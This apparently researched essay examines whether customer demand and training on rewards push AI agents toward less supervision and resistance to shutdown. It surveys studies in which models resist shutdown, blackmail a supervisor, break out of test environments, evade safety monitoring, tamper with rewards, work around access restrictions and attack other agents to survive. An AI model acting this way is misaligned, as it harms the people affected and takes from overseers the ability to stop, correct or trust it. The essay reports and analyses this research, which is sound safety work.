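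As people run more agents, they also have less time to watch each one. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) found that by August, agents at the company were working six hours for every hour worked by an employee. Even an employee who did nothing but watch agents could give each one only ten minutes per hour. Non-technical staff would have needed half the working week to read everything their agents wrote.

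Developers would have few prompts to read if agents needed approval only for irreversible actions. Anthropic estimated in February that irreversible actions made up 0.8% of the actions agents took through its API, so an agent that took 1,000 actions a day would produce about eight prompts. The estimate is approximate because Claude classified the actions.

These records don't show whether a model is willing to stop. When a developer interrupts a coding agent, the software running the model normally halts it, so the log entry is the same whether the model accepted the interruption or would have resisted it if it could. Summer Yue's case was different because her messages reached the agent as more text to read, and it kept going.

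Questions from the agent can't replace this evidence, because an agent could ask good questions about a task and still object to abandoning it. Anthropic found that Claude asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest, and more often than people interrupted it. Baumann and colleagues, by contrast, found that agents rarely asked. Claude's most common reason for stopping was to offer a choice between approaches, and only 11% of its stops were to get approval for an action.

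### A test with planted faults

Researchers could test whether developers are abandoning oversight or moving it to another stage by planting faults in three places: an approval prompt, a plan, and the agent's work after the developer has approved a sound plan. Mitchell and colleagues call such known errors "canaries" and suggest using them to check whether reviewers are still alert. Because the researchers would choose the faults, a drop in the number people caught could not be due to agents making fewer mistakes.

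The study would need developers who were new to agents and worked on their own projects, and safeguards to stop the planted faults from doing damage. Researchers would test the same people in their first month and again in their sixth, and record the early results of anyone who quit. With about 300 developers, the researchers could detect a fall from 30% to 20% in the share who caught a given kind of fault.

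| Where the fault is | If developers abandon oversight | If developers move it |
|---|---|---|
| An approval prompt | They catch fewer | They catch fewer |
| A plan | They catch fewer | They catch as many or more |
| Work that departs from an approved plan | They catch fewer, or stop the agent later | They catch as many or more, at least as quickly |

The faults would have to be dangerous steps, since developers already object readily to clumsy code. For the third kind, the researchers should record how many seconds pass between the agent's first wrong action and the developer's interruption, and how much the agent could have done in that time.

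## What sellers advertise and investors pay for

Developers dislike approval prompts, so fewer interruptions have become a selling point. In *Running auto mode in production*, Vorwerck (2026) tells Anthropic's customers that Claude Code now works nine times longer "between interruptions" than under its previous default. One example is an engineer at Nuro, a self-driving technology company, whose agent ran from 10 p.m. to 5 a.m. Most of the interruptions that Anthropic removed were presumably approval prompts, which it had added as a safeguard.

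Advertisements show what companies think buyers want. Prices and investments are better evidence of demand because someone has to pay, but they are harder to interpret.

### What sellers promise

Most of the pitches offer autonomy in the strict sense. Amazon's *The first three frontier agents revolutionize how you build, secure, and operate* (2025) announces agents that work "for hours or days without constant intervention". *Frontier agents*, the product page from Amazon's cloud business, AWS, leaves out the word "constant".

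Other pitches emphasize persistence or initiative. Replit's *Agent 3 Launch* (2025) advertises an app-building agent that can run for up to 200 minutes. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, promised in a post that it "keeps going where others get stuck" (quoted in TestingCatalog's *ICYMI Replit launches Agent 3 for autonomous workflows and testing*). OpenAI's Dots are still the clearest example of initiative.

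Products for businesses less often appear to have agency. Amazon calls one of its agents a "virtual developer" and another a "virtual security engineer", but these titles suggest that the agent does a job more than that it has a self. They also encourage customers to compare the agent's price with an employee's salary.

Sellers usually advertise some form of control as well.

| Product | Main promise | Control advertised with it |
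|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT agent | Handles tasks from start to finish | The user can interrupt at any point |
| ChatGPT Work | Stays with a project for hours | The user decides when it needs approval |
| Dots | Help before the user asks | A refund request starts once the user approves |
| OpenAI Presence | Resolves customers' problems without staff | The company decides when the agent needs approval |
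| Claude Code's auto mode | Longer work between interruptions | Automated review, with manual approval for sensitive work |
| Replit Agent 3 | Up to 200 minutes of autonomous work | Live monitoring |
| AWS frontier agents | Hours or days without intervention | Developers review the output |

Four of these seven pitches mention approval features, and one promises that the user can interrupt the agent. The pitches for ChatGPT Work, Presence and auto mode mention neither a stop button nor a way to undo what an agent has done. OpenAI's *ChatGPT is now a partner for your most ambitious work* (2026) says users of ChatGPT Work can "steer the work as priorities change", which is close to stopping it but not the same. Sellers may consider a stop button too ordinary to advertise.

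*The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng et al., 2026) gives a more systematic count, based on developers' documentation. Of 30 prominent agents available at the end of 2025, 20 had a documented way to pause or stop them. Four others ran autonomously with no documented way to stop them: Alibaba's MobileAgent, HubSpot Breeze, IBM watsonx and n8n. The researchers did not test the agents, so some may have undocumented stop buttons, and some of the documented controls may work badly.

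Some business platforms only let a customer stop all its agents at once or withdraw an agent from use, which is a drastic way to deal with one bad task. According to the AI Agent Index's *ChatGPT Agent* entry, the agent can ask its user for feedback but sometimes carries on if the user doesn't answer.

### Defining the autonomy premium

The autonomy premium is the extra price or valuation that a product earns for acting with less supervision. Measuring it requires comparing two products that differ only in how much supervision they need. Companies rarely sell such a pair, because agents that need less supervision are usually also newer and more capable.

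Suppose an older agent with approval prompts sells for $40 a month and a newer one without them sells for $100. If the newer agent would sell for $90 with approval prompts, customers are paying $50 of the $60 difference for the better model and only $10, the autonomy premium, for less supervision.

In real products, the effect of restrictions on demand is hard to separate from the effect of unreliability. OpenAI's Operator, an early agent for browsing the web, had heavy restrictions because its models were unreliable. According to *Meet the OpenAI Engineer Leading ChatGPT’s Biggest Transformation Yet*, neither Operator nor its successor, ChatGPT agent, saw significant adoption. OpenClaw had few restrictions and took off, but this doesn't establish that restrictions put people off Operator, since its unreliability could also explain the low adoption.

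AutoGPT is a counterexample. It had plenty of autonomy in 2023, but its agents got stuck in loops and people soon stopped using it, according to a commentary from the technology publisher O'Reilly. The commentary attributes OpenClaw's success partly to its initiative and its integration with messaging apps, but describes better models as its one critical advantage over AutoGPT. Claude Code was the most popular coding agent at Nuro by March 2026, when it still asked for approval by default. Capability seems to explain these four cases better than autonomy does, although browsing, coding and running errands are different markets.

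The price of Dots also suggests that the premium may be small. OpenAI extended them from its $100 plan to its $20 plan at no extra cost, and told Ortiz that more efficient models had made this possible. At the same time, it gave Dots a new way to sign in to websites. The lowest price for access to Dots therefore fell by 80%, although they hadn't become less autonomous. OpenAI may have accepted a lower price to compete with Meta's Muse, and the $100 plan includes other things, so the price cut isn't a clean test either.

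A seller could run a clean one by offering customers, at random, one of three versions of the same agent:

- In version A, the customer approves risky actions.
- In version B, the seller's staff approve them.
- In version C, nobody does.

The versions would need to be equally fast and do equally good work. The difference between what customers pay for A and B would measure how much they value the labour they save by not supervising. The difference between B and C would show whether they also value the absence of a supervisor. If they paid $90 for A and $100 for both B and C, the whole $10 premium would be for saved labour.

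Some customers might prefer C because they don't want the seller's staff to see their files, so the researchers would have to ask about privacy. Others might pay less for C than for B because they value having somebody check. The researchers could measure what buyers pay for shutdownability by comparing C with a fourth version that is the same except for an independent stop control.

### How pricing can reward removing people

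Software companies have traditionally charged for each employee who uses a product. This gives them a reason to want people in the process, because a customer who replaces ten employees with an agent needs ten fewer licences. *Rethinking B2B Software Pricing in the Agentic AI Era* (Dharani, Pineda and colleagues, 2025), a Boston Consulting Group (BCG) article, describes five alternatives for selling agents. Each gives the seller a different interest in human supervision.

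| What the customer pays for | What the seller gains from |
|---|---|
| Computing resources | Longer runs, whether or not anyone supervises |
| Each agent, at a price like a salary | Agents that need fewer supervisors |
| Each interaction | More interactions, useful or not |
| Each completed job | Agents that finish the job |
| A financial result, such as lower costs | Anything that improves the result, including fewer staff |

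Charging per completed job can reward sellers most directly for removing people from the work. One customer-service company in the BCG article charges only when its agent resolves a query "without human intervention", so it earns nothing if the agent hands the query to an employee.

Suppose the fee is $1 and each attempt uses 10 cents of computing. The seller gains from letting its agent try whenever the chance of success is above 10%. The customer sees it differently. Handing the query to an employee straight away costs the customer $4, while a failed attempt costs that $4 plus $5 in lost goodwill. If p is the agent's chance of success, trying is cheaper for the customer only when

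p × 1 + (1 − p) × 9 < 4,

which requires a chance above 62.5%. Whenever the chance is between 10% and 62.5%, the seller earns more by keeping people out and the customer loses by it.

A contract can reduce this conflict. In the example, an attempt is worth making, counting both sides' costs, when its chance of success is above about 57%. A penalty of about $1.08 for each failed attempt would give the seller the same threshold. In practice, the customer-service company lets its clients cap the number of paid resolutions and has set up arbitration for disputes about whether the agent solved the problem.

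OpenAI advertises a similar measure of success. When it introduced Presence, a product for customer service and internal company work, OpenAI (2026) reported that the agent on its own phone line resolved 75% of issues without human assistance and that handoffs to people had fallen by 15 percentage points in ten days. It also said the agent had met or exceeded the standards it sets for human support staff. These are good results if the avoided handoffs were unnecessary. But a company that judges its agent by how rarely it hands off calls could fail to notice callers who needed a person and gave up.

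Charging for an agent as if it were an employee creates a weaker incentive to remove human supervision. Dharani and colleagues mention a rumour that OpenAI would charge $20,000 a month for a research agent. Suppose an agent does work that would otherwise cost $10,000 a month in wages. If one supervisor earning $10,000 a month watches five agents, supervision costs $2,000 per agent, so the customer will pay at most $8,000 for each agent. The seller could charge up to $2,000 more if the customer did without the supervisor. If the supervisor could watch 20 agents, supervision would cost only $500 per agent, and the seller would gain much less from removing the supervisor.

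These incentives matter less if few customers pay this way. Dharani and colleagues say payment per completed job is among the least popular pricing models, because sellers and customers struggle to agree on what counts as completed. They cite a survey by the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz in which 47% of buyers had trouble defining measurable outcomes. BCG expects this pricing model to become more common, but it advises companies on making the change.

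Customers who pay for computing have a financial reason to want a way to stop an agent. S&P Global's *Pricing the agentic enterprise* (2026) describes buyers' fear that an agent could run up a large bill while working on a hard problem in the background. The seller earns more when the agent keeps working, so the customer needs a limit. OpenAI lets business customers set spending controls on ChatGPT Work. A spending cap that halts an agent is a crude stop control that customers want even if they have never worried about AI safety, though it would not stop an agent that causes harm while spending little.

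Some sellers avoid the problem by charging for something the agent can't easily increase. Phaidra, whose agents manage cooling in data centres, charges per megawatt of the building's capacity. It earns the same whether its agent acts alone or asks an engineer first, unless customers prefer one approach enough to change supplier.

### What business buyers say they want

In BCG's survey, 91% of IT buyers were interested only in partially autonomous agents, which shows that few of them wanted to remove people completely in 2025. The BCG article doesn't give the number of buyers or define "partially autonomous". The term could cover an agent that works all night and asks only before it spends money, or one that asks before every step, so the result is weak evidence of how much supervision buyers wanted to keep.

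S&P Global's 2025 survey found that 24% of respondents fully supported autonomous behaviour and considered it essential, 34% were cautiously optimistic but wanted careful governance, and 37% were neutral or concerned. In its chart, S&P Global emphasises that over half were supportive or cautiously optimistic. It would be equally accurate to say that about three-quarters did not call autonomy essential.

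Industrial buyers have the strongest reservations, according to S&P Global. They worry about agents displacing workers, making decisions that nobody checks, and "runaway autonomy", which can be more expensive in heavy industry than an unexpected computing bill. Sellers therefore often start with software that only recommends actions, which lets buyers test an agent's judgement before it controls anything. Phaidra, for example, offers a read-only layer for a data centre's systems as well as agents that can adjust the cooling. This approach suggests that sellers see buyers' caution as something to overcome, and that supervision may shrink as trust grows.

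Some customers want agents to take routine actions without approval but still want people to check the riskier ones. Before Anthropic released auto mode, Kai Zhou, an engineer at Nuro, began building a substitute that approved the routine 90% of actions automatically and sent sensitive ones to a person. Nuro's engineers hated answering approval prompts, but the company thought skipping the checks entirely was too dangerous for security and legal reasons. At Garner Health, a healthcare technology company, the platform engineering manager set auto mode not to approve messages to other people. An engineer at Gusto still checks each action by hand when an agent works on live systems.

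Anthropic chose these customers to advertise auto mode, so they probably like it more than most users do. Even they kept a person in charge of the actions that worried them. They wanted fewer approval prompts, but none asked for an agent that was harder to stop.

### RAND's comparison of tools and agents

If agents save enough labour, companies and governments could have a strong reason to accept less supervision. *Quantifying AI's Economic Potential* (Sytsma, 2025), a report from the research organisation RAND, estimates how large the gain could be by comparing two imagined economies from 2025 to 2045. In "Tool World", AI only helps people work and do research. In "Agent World", AI can also replace workers and researchers, and companies can create more agents by buying more computing power.

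Sytsma ran 1,000 simulations with different assumptions about how capable agents become and how much computing they need.

| | Tool World | Agent World |
|---|---|---|
| Average growth per year | 2.0% | 5.8% |
| Median growth per year | 2.0% | 4.6% |

By 2045, Agent World's economy is on average about 3.6 times as large as Tool World's, but a few extreme simulations raise this average a great deal. Growth at the median rates for 20 years would make Agent World only about 1.7 times as large. In about 2% of the simulations, Tool World grows slightly faster, because agents need too much computing and add too little.

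Most of the difference comes from how Sytsma defines the two worlds. Output in the model depends on capital, technology and labour raised to the power 0.65. If 100 workers are joined by 100 agents, each as productive as a person, labour doubles and output is multiplied by 2^0.65, a rise of about 57% before any effect on capital or research. Only people count as labour in Tool World, so AI can't add to output in this way. Sytsma acknowledges that this makes Tool World's slower growth unsurprising.

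The model covers the effect of adding labour and has no variable for whether people can stop the agents. Suppose five of the 100 workers stopped producing and supervised the 100 agents full time. Labour would still rise from 100 to 195, and output would rise by about 54% instead of 57%. The economy could keep nearly all of the immediate gain with one supervisor for every 20 agents. This would be harder if agents vastly outnumbered people, as in some of the simulations.

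Sytsma also finds that the benefits to research grow sharply once agents make up more than 90% of researchers. A laboratory could pass 90% without removing any people, by adding ten agents for every human researcher.

The figures are an upper estimate of the economic benefit, because Agent World assumes that developers have already solved safety and control, and it leaves out the disruption of moving to such an economy. Sytsma calculates that restricting AI to tools until 2045 would be worthwhile, on average, if it brought other benefits, such as safety, worth 1.2 to 2.8 times current annual GDP. That is a very high price for safety in ordinary policy, but perhaps not for avoiding a permanent loss of control. The trade-off looks less stark if agents can do the work and remain corrigible, but the two worlds don't treat that as a separate case.

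### What investors are paying for

William Blair, an investment bank, reports that start-ups building AI agents raised nearly $2 billion in the first half of 2025, and that some attracted substantial funding before they had any revenue. The bank warns that valuations often assume rapid adoption, lasting advantages over competitors and little regulation.

None of this shows that investors pay extra for autonomy itself. William Blair's case for investing in agents rests on labour shortages and the pressure to raise productivity. An investor who accepts that case might want fewer approval prompts, since answering them takes paid working time, but has no reason to object to an off switch.

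Replit's funding shows why it is hard to tell what investors are paying for. On 10 September 2025, the company announced Agent 3 and a funding round that valued it at $3 billion. The new agent could run for 200 minutes, up from between 2 and 20 minutes for earlier versions. But the trade publication VKTR reports that Replit's revenue had already risen from $2.8 million to $150 million in less than a year. Earlier agents, which needed attention far more often, had produced that growth. Investors may have accepted a valuation of 20 times that $150 million because of the growth, the market for software, the new agent or all three.

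Comparing average valuations for "agentic" and other start-ups would not solve this, because any company can adopt the label and the most popular label changes from year to year. BCG says that customers are willing to pay extra for agentic features, but its evidence is a survey by the investment firm ICONIQ Capital, in which 68% of software sellers charged separately for AI enhancements or limited them to premium plans. That figure describes how sellers price AI features in general, and it doesn't show how much more customers paid or whether they paid for less supervision.

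The evidence so far suggests that investors and business customers value autonomy mainly because they expect it to save labour. BCG found that customers see more value in an agent that completes a whole task than in one that handles an isolated step, which fits this explanation. *AWS Unveils ‘Frontier Agents’ That Can Code, Test and Diagnose*, in MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East, reports a finding from Amazon's internal research that also fits: development teams were most effective when agents worked independently for longer. Those teams also gave their agents broader goals and ran several tasks at once, so the benefit may not have come from independence.

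The premium could also change as more companies buy agents. *An Economy of AI Agents* (Hadfield and Koh, 2025) points out that an agent's value to one buyer depends on which agents others have bought, and treats how competition affects agents' design and pricing as an open question for economists. A firm whose suppliers use human negotiators might pay nothing extra for a purchasing agent that negotiates without approval. If the suppliers switched to agents that withdrew offers after ten seconds, waiting for a person's approval could lose the deal. The firm would then pay for autonomy even if approval took almost no staff time, as Gwern's argument about competition predicts.

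To separate the two motives, investors or researchers would need to know how many hours each start-up's product saves its customers after subtracting supervision time. They could then compare start-ups with similar net savings, revenue growth, profit margins and computing costs. If those whose agents asked for approval less often still had higher valuations, investors would probably be rewarding autonomy itself, or betting that customers will soon need it to keep up with their competitors. If their valuations were no higher, a company could satisfy its investors by reducing the time customers spend supervising its agents, and would have no financial reason to make the agents harder to stop.

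## Whether training on what users reward produces resistance to shutdown

Even if nobody pays for an agent that is harder to stop, developers could train one by accident, because rewarding the qualities buyers do like might also produce resistance to shutdown. The argument that demand reduces shutdownability depends on this link, since approval prompts and default settings affect how closely people watch a model but not how it responds when they try to stop it.

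Training on users' ratings might teach a model to talk, and perhaps act, as though it wanted to keep running. Rewarding finished tasks might also teach a model to keep going when somebody tries to interrupt it.

### From users' ratings to a wish to continue

In preference training, people compare pairs of answers and choose the one they like better. Developers usually train a scoring model to predict those choices, then train the main model to give answers that score well.

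A slight preference among raters can greatly change a model's behaviour. Suppose raters choose the warmer of two answers 55% of the time. Under the usual formula, the warmer answer scores higher by ln(0.55/0.45), or about 0.2. Full training then multiplies the odds of a warm answer by e^(0.2/β), where β sets how strongly training holds the model to its original behaviour. If β is 0.1, the odds become about 7.4 times as high, so a model that gave warm answers 10% of the time would give them about 45% of the time.

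Warmth is harmless in itself. For ratings to produce resistance to shutdown, four further things must hold:

- Raters like answers that express a wish to continue, or like some other quality that comes with such a wish.
- The developer lets this preference into training instead of adding a rule against it.
- The model expresses the wish in situations unlike the ones it trained on.
- The wish affects what the model does when it has tools and somebody tries to stop it.

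Ethan Perez and colleagues provided early evidence in 2022, when they found that language models with more preference training expressed a greater desire to avoid shutdown. They measured this by asking the models questions, so the result doesn't show whether the models would have done anything to prevent shutdown.

Developers have since trained models away from such talk. *When AI Says It Feels* (Ishikawa, Ikeda and Ohba, 2026) states that preference training now generally keeps models from expressing feelings. It cites rules from 2022 under which a model should not claim to have preferences, feelings or opinions. Preference training therefore reflects what developers decide to reward as well as what users enjoy. Companion app developers have less reason to adopt such a rule, because an app that seems sorry when users leave can keep them talking.

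Rules don't keep out every trait that raters like, though. Ishikawa and colleagues cite research showing that leading AI assistants commonly flatter their users, partly because people prefer answers that match their own beliefs. In a 2025 experiment by El and Zou, models trained to win an audience's approval in a competitive setting also showed more harmful behaviours. Training on ratings can therefore produce traits that developers didn't intend. But raters see and enjoy flattery in the answer itself, while most never try to shut the model down and so don't see whether it would resist.

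### Models trained to express feelings

Ishikawa and colleagues tested what happens when training encourages talk of feelings. They took five small models from the Qwen, Gemma and Llama families, the largest with 8 billion parameters, and trained them on 90 questions such as "Do you want to continue existing?" and "Do you fear death?" Each model scored its own answers, and training rewarded the ones that sounded most like a being with feelings and a will. The researchers also trained copies to be more machine-like and compared the two groups.

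The models learned to express feelings, intentions and self-awareness. They were more robust than the machine-like copies to questions that invite flattery and less biased when the context made the right answer clear, but less truthful on factual questions.

The improvement on flattery is hard to interpret. In one test, the model was told that its answer was wrong and asked whether it was sure. Some training questions concerned resistance to change, including whether the model felt resistant when somebody denied its opinion. A model that keeps its answer after such training may be more reliable or just more stubborn. The experiment included no shutdown test, so it doesn't show whether any stubbornness would extend to being switched off. The reward also came from the models themselves, not from users, who might have found the new behavior annoying.

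Another experiment shows that models can learn this kind of talk without being trained on it directly. Ishikawa and colleagues report that Chua and colleagues (2026) trained models on text in which an AI claimed to be conscious. The models then expressed sadness about shutdown, dislike of having people monitor their reasoning, and a desire for lasting memory and autonomy, although the training text mentioned none of these. The effect was largest in OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and smaller in two models with downloadable weights. But the models remained cooperative and helpful on practical tasks. A company that gave its agent a richer inner life to please customers could therefore end up with an agent that talks about shutdown in ways nobody planned. There is much weaker evidence that such talk leads to action.

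### From finished tasks to persistence

Developers also train agents by giving them practice tasks and rewarding success. Customers want agents that finish jobs, so this training follows demand more directly than training on ratings does. It produces resistance to shutdown only if four conditions hold. Working around a restriction must sometimes earn more reward than stopping, and the model must learn to work around restrictions as a general habit. It must also treat a person's attempt to stop it as another restriction, and the rest of its training must not teach it to reliably make an exception for such attempts.

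In an invented example, an agent lacks permission to open a file it needs. If it works around the block, it has a 60% chance of finishing the task, which earns 1 point. A monitor catches 10% of workarounds and deducts 2 points for each, so a workaround is worth 0.6 − 0.1 × 2 = 0.4 points on average. If stopping to report the problem earns nothing, training pushes the agent towards workarounds. The developer could reverse this by giving half a point for stopping to report. With penalties alone, the deduction would have to exceed 6 points per caught workaround, because the monitor catches so few.

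Real training contains mistakes of this kind. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that the company froze changes to its training environments for about a month in April 2026 and flagged more than 10% of the environments for problems, including tasks that were broken and rewards that a model could earn by cheating. Anthropic had been producing environments faster than its systems could vet them, and human reviewers had sometimes dismissed correct warnings as false alarms. Anthropic doesn't attribute the pace to customers, though competition for them is a plausible reason to hurry.

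The company then tested whether the habit spreads. It trained a model of its large Opus class on 80 real environments in which cheating could earn rewards. In simulations, the model broke out of its test environment and attacked other computer systems. It was willing to tamper with its own reward function and to give advice on making bioweapons if that would satisfy a grader, and it repeatedly tried to get around safety monitoring to cheat on a task. Anthropic also ran the cybersecurity simulations on the version of the model from before this training and on several public models, and none misbehaved to the same degree.

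This is good evidence that rewards for success can teach a general willingness to do harm, since the comparison with the earlier version rules out many other explanations. Evading the monitoring comes closest to resisting shutdown, because the model treated a form of oversight as an obstacle. But Anthropic chose the environments for their flaws, and a customer who wants an agent to finish the job hasn't asked it to cheat. Anthropic also doesn't report in its summary what the model did when somebody tried to switch it off.

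### Restrictions that Claude worked around

Claude has shown a milder form of the same habit outside simulations. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), published in October, sorts the cases into four groups:

- Claude exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server.
- It submitted a sensitive form on a real website when it should not have.
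- It got around a restriction to reach data that required an access token or a fee.
- It used link-shortening services to avoid limits on the tool it used to fetch web pages.

Anthropic calls most of this behaviour "persistence", which it defines as Claude working around a restriction instead of stopping when it can't complete a task as given. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) describes one case. Anthropic had asked Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, to make up example tasks on random web pages and carry them out. On a Philadelphia police site, it filled in a form to say it might have information about an unsolved murder. The tip is listed as spam in the site's records, and nobody forwarded it to detectives.

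The false tip looks more like poor judgement about what counts as an example than determination to get past an obstacle. The link-shortening case fits the argument better because Claude treated a deliberate limit as a technical fault, and training that rewards finishing tasks may do little to teach a model to distinguish the two.

Anthropic found that the cases had minimal real-world impact. They are evidence only about restrictions, because the report describes Claude failing to stop by itself, not defying a person who had told it to stop. In the company's more serious incidents, Claude models gained unauthorised access to real systems during cybersecurity tests. Anthropic found that the models stayed focused on the exercises, never tried to conceal what they had done, and in some cases tried to stop the task. When researchers edited one transcript to make it clearer that the systems were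 real, Claude Mythos 5 still attacked them. This shows a dangerous willingness to finish an assignment, but a model determined to stay in operation would be unlikely to have tried to end the exercise.

### Thirteen models and a shutdown warning

The most direct evidence comes from Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues at Palisade Research, who gave thirteen leading models a series of maths problems (summarised in Thorstad 2026, *Revisiting the shutdown problem*). The models had to run a command to get each new problem. Partway through, a message warned them that running the command again would trigger a script to shut them down. Schlatter and colleagues counted a model as resisting if it still answered later problems.

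The three most capable models, OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4, resisted shutdown 88% to 95% of the time. Telling them to allow it made a large difference.

| What the instructions said about shutdown | How often models resisted |
|---|---|
| Nothing in advance | 88–95% for o3, GPT-5 and Grok 4 |
| Comply with it | 0% for GPT-5, 2% for o3, 72% for Grok 4 |
| Comply even if it interferes with the task | 67% for Grok 4 |
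| Compliance takes priority over any other instruction | 2% for Grok 4 |

Thorstad, a philosopher who doubts that this work supports fears of existential catastrophe, isn't surprised by the results in the first row, because the researchers had told the models to complete a task and given them no reason to think shutdown would do anything but interrupt it. He adds that the study covers one task, in which the models did no significant harm, and that most of the resistance after clear instructions came from Grok 4. He thinks the results for the other twelve models might even be evidence against widespread resistance.

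These are good reasons not to infer a catastrophe from a test that uses maths problems. They matter less for ordinary products, because an owner needs to be able to stop an agent even when its task is harmless, such as selling a car. The reassurance from the other twelve models also depends on the instructions to put shutdown first, because without them o3 and GPT-5 resisted about nine times in ten. Few customers will remember to give an agent that instruction. A developer can add it for everyone, but Grok 4's results show that a mild version may not be enough.

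### Self-preservation, task focus or confusion

Researchers at Google DeepMind repeated the experiment with clearer instructions. According to Thorstad, resistance disappeared in the three models they tested once the instructions explained that running the usual command again would allow shutdown. It stayed at zero when the researchers told the models they would be wiped and replaced with a more capable system. A model with a strong wish to survive should have resisted most in that case.

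The models complied every time the DeepMind team asked them to shut down after they had finished the problems. This suggests that their resistance came from focus on the task rather than self-preservation, because they resisted only while they had work left to do. Confusion probably contributed too, since Gemini 2.5 Pro's reasoning often raised the possibility that the warning was part of the puzzle.

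One of the Palisade researchers has since agreed that a drive to complete tasks explains much of the behaviour, but optimists and pessimists still disagree about how reassuring that is. Optimists argue, much as Paul Christiano did to Soares, that people can still change what a model pursues by changing its instructions. Pessimists reply that almost any long task gives a model a reason to avoid shutdown, so it can work out that reason anew each time without ever valuing its own survival. They think developers would have to anticipate and forbid each harmful shortcut, and that the number of shortcuts would grow as models improved.

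For the argument about demand, task focus is a more worrying explanation than a wish to survive, because customers pay for agents that finish tasks and a wish to survive would have little to do with that. Some researchers suspect that models behave as though an automatic grader from training were still watching, and put the imagined grade ahead of the instructions. This would connect the behaviour in the maths experiment directly to rewards for success. It is still a guess, because nobody compared the same models before and after such training.

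OpenAI has found that confusion about tests can make agents look worse than they are. Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, compared six models' decisions in safety tests with comparable decisions in real use. In the tests, agents working on long tasks met a warning, a restriction or an obstacle. All six models did worse in the tests, and the gap was largest for those that most often misstated the test's purpose. Telling an agent that it was in a test made no significant difference, but telling it the correct purpose raised its success rate, and telling it an incorrect purpose lowered that rate.

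Models that mistake a shutdown warning for part of a puzzle may resist less in real use than the Palisade figures suggest. Experiments could also understate misbehavior. In Anthropic's 2025 blackmail simulations, Claude misbehaved more when it stated that the situation was real than when it stated that it was in a test. Neither result provides a fixed correction for other experiments.

### Whether the behaviour comes from pre-training

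A model first learns from a huge amount of human writing, in a stage called pre-training, before any ratings or practice tasks. It could have picked up self-preservation during this stage, in which case users' rewards would not be the cause.

Masumori and Ikegami favour this explanation in *Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?* (2025). They put agents in a simulated world where running out of energy meant death, but did not tell them to survive. In one test, two agents had almost no energy and no way to find more, but either could attack the other and take its energy. GPT-4o attacked in 83% of trials and two Gemini models in 50%. Five other models never attacked, and Claude 3.5 Haiku shared its energy in 83% of trials. The percentages are all multiples of one-sixth, which suggests only about six trials per model. GPT-4o's attack rate fell to 17% when the instructions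 described the situation as a game.

In another test, agents were told to fetch treasure through a lethal poison zone. GPT-4o, GPT-4.1-mini and Claude 3.5 Haiku obeyed only a third of the time, but always when the route was safe. Masumori and Ikegami interpret this as self-preservation overriding the task. But the agents that entered the poison made less than half as much progress as on the safe route, presumably because it killed them, so an agent pursuing only the treasure might also have stayed out.

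Pre-training alone doesn't easily explain the differences between models. All of these models had learned from large amounts of human writing, yet some attacked and others shared. Later training may account for the difference, although the companies' pre-training text wasn't identical either.

In a well-known 2025 simulation, Claude 4 read fictional emails showing that a supervisor planned to shut it down and was having an affair, and it threatened to reveal the affair unless he cancelled the shutdown. Gulf News' *Claude blackmail threats linked to 'evil AI' narratives online, Anthropic says* reports that Anthropic now traces this behaviour to internet text portraying AI as evil and interested in self-preservation. Anthropic says it has removed the behaviour completely from newer models. Its researchers have since found other problems in simulations, such as agents hiding a code change or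 altering records, which Anthropic discusses as separate failures. Passing the blackmail test therefore doesn't mean a model is corrigible in general.

If Anthropic is right that the model first learned to blackmail from stories, customer demand didn't cause the behavior. Demand could still affect whether such a tendency survives, because rewarding models for finishing tasks might strengthen it.

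### A trait that nobody rewarded

Markets can also change agents without retraining them. *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market* (Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues, October 2026) describes a simulation in which groups of twenty agents worked on arithmetic problems. The agents all used the same model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, and differed only in their written instructions. When an agent ran out of money, a new agent with an altered copy of a profitable agent's instructions replaced it.

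In two markets, each agent started with 1,000 units of money and earned 100 for any answer. One market fined agents 500 for a wrong answer. The other had no fine for wrong answers but charged agents 1 unit for each token (a word or piece of a word) they wrote. A third group had no money, and the researchers removed two agents at random each round.

| | Accuracy, first and last round | Tokens per problem, first and last round |
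|---|---|---|
| Market that fined mistakes | 37% → 94% | 312 → 443 |
| Market that charged for tokens | 37% → 10% | 309 → 160 |
| No market | 38% → 67% | 310 → 383 |

In the market that charged for tokens, wrong answers were never rewarded, but agents that showed their working went bankrupt. An agent that wrote 309 tokens per problem lost 209 units a round and went bankrupt in the fifth round. One that wrote 160 tokens lost 60 units a round and lasted until the seventeenth. Agents that wrote less also made more mistakes, so accuracy collapsed as answers got shorter. Nobody had told the agents about the payment rules, so they could not have planned this outcome.

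The market could similarly select for both persistence and resistance to shutdown if the companies whose agents give up least often win the most customers, and those agents are also harder to stop. Pilgrim and colleagues knew in advance that models do arithmetic better when they write out the steps, but nobody has established a similar link between persistence and resistance to shutdown.

Customers would also have to give no weight to whether an agent can be shut down, just as the second market gave no weight to mistakes. A modest fine for wrong answers would probably have preserved some accuracy in that market. Real buyers care whether an agent stops, but they test this so rarely that it could still have no effect on the price.

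### Rewards for stopping

Training can teach an agent to stop as well as to persist. Thorstad gives the example of his dog, which picks up something disgusting on a walk and drops it when asked. Other things being equal, the dog would rather eat it, but his request changes its preference. An agent could likewise prefer to finish a task but prefer to stop if someone asks. Thornley's theorems make such an agent harder to design, though Thorstad argues that some natural responses avoid their conclusion by rejecting an assumption.

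The experiments offer some support. GPT-5 resisted shutdown about nine times in ten without an instruction to comply and never with one, so its training had evidently taught it to give such instructions great weight. Anthropic found that practice environments designed to teach good behaviour can substantially reduce cheating and the pursuit of rewards. It also began changing its training after the incidents it described in October, to make them less likely. A public complaint from the police is also an indirect form of market pressure.

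Preference training might discourage agents from overstepping, if users rate them lower for it. In Oh and colleagues' study of proactive agents, people trusted an agent less after it overstepped, even when it did no harm. Developers who interrupt coding agents often do so because the agent changed more than they had asked.

Users can rate only what they notice, and requests to stop are rare. If one rated session in a thousand included such a request, 100,000 sessions would provide only 100 examples, spread over every kind of task. Developers therefore can't rely on ratings alone to train agents to stop, but they can easily create thousands more examples themselves.

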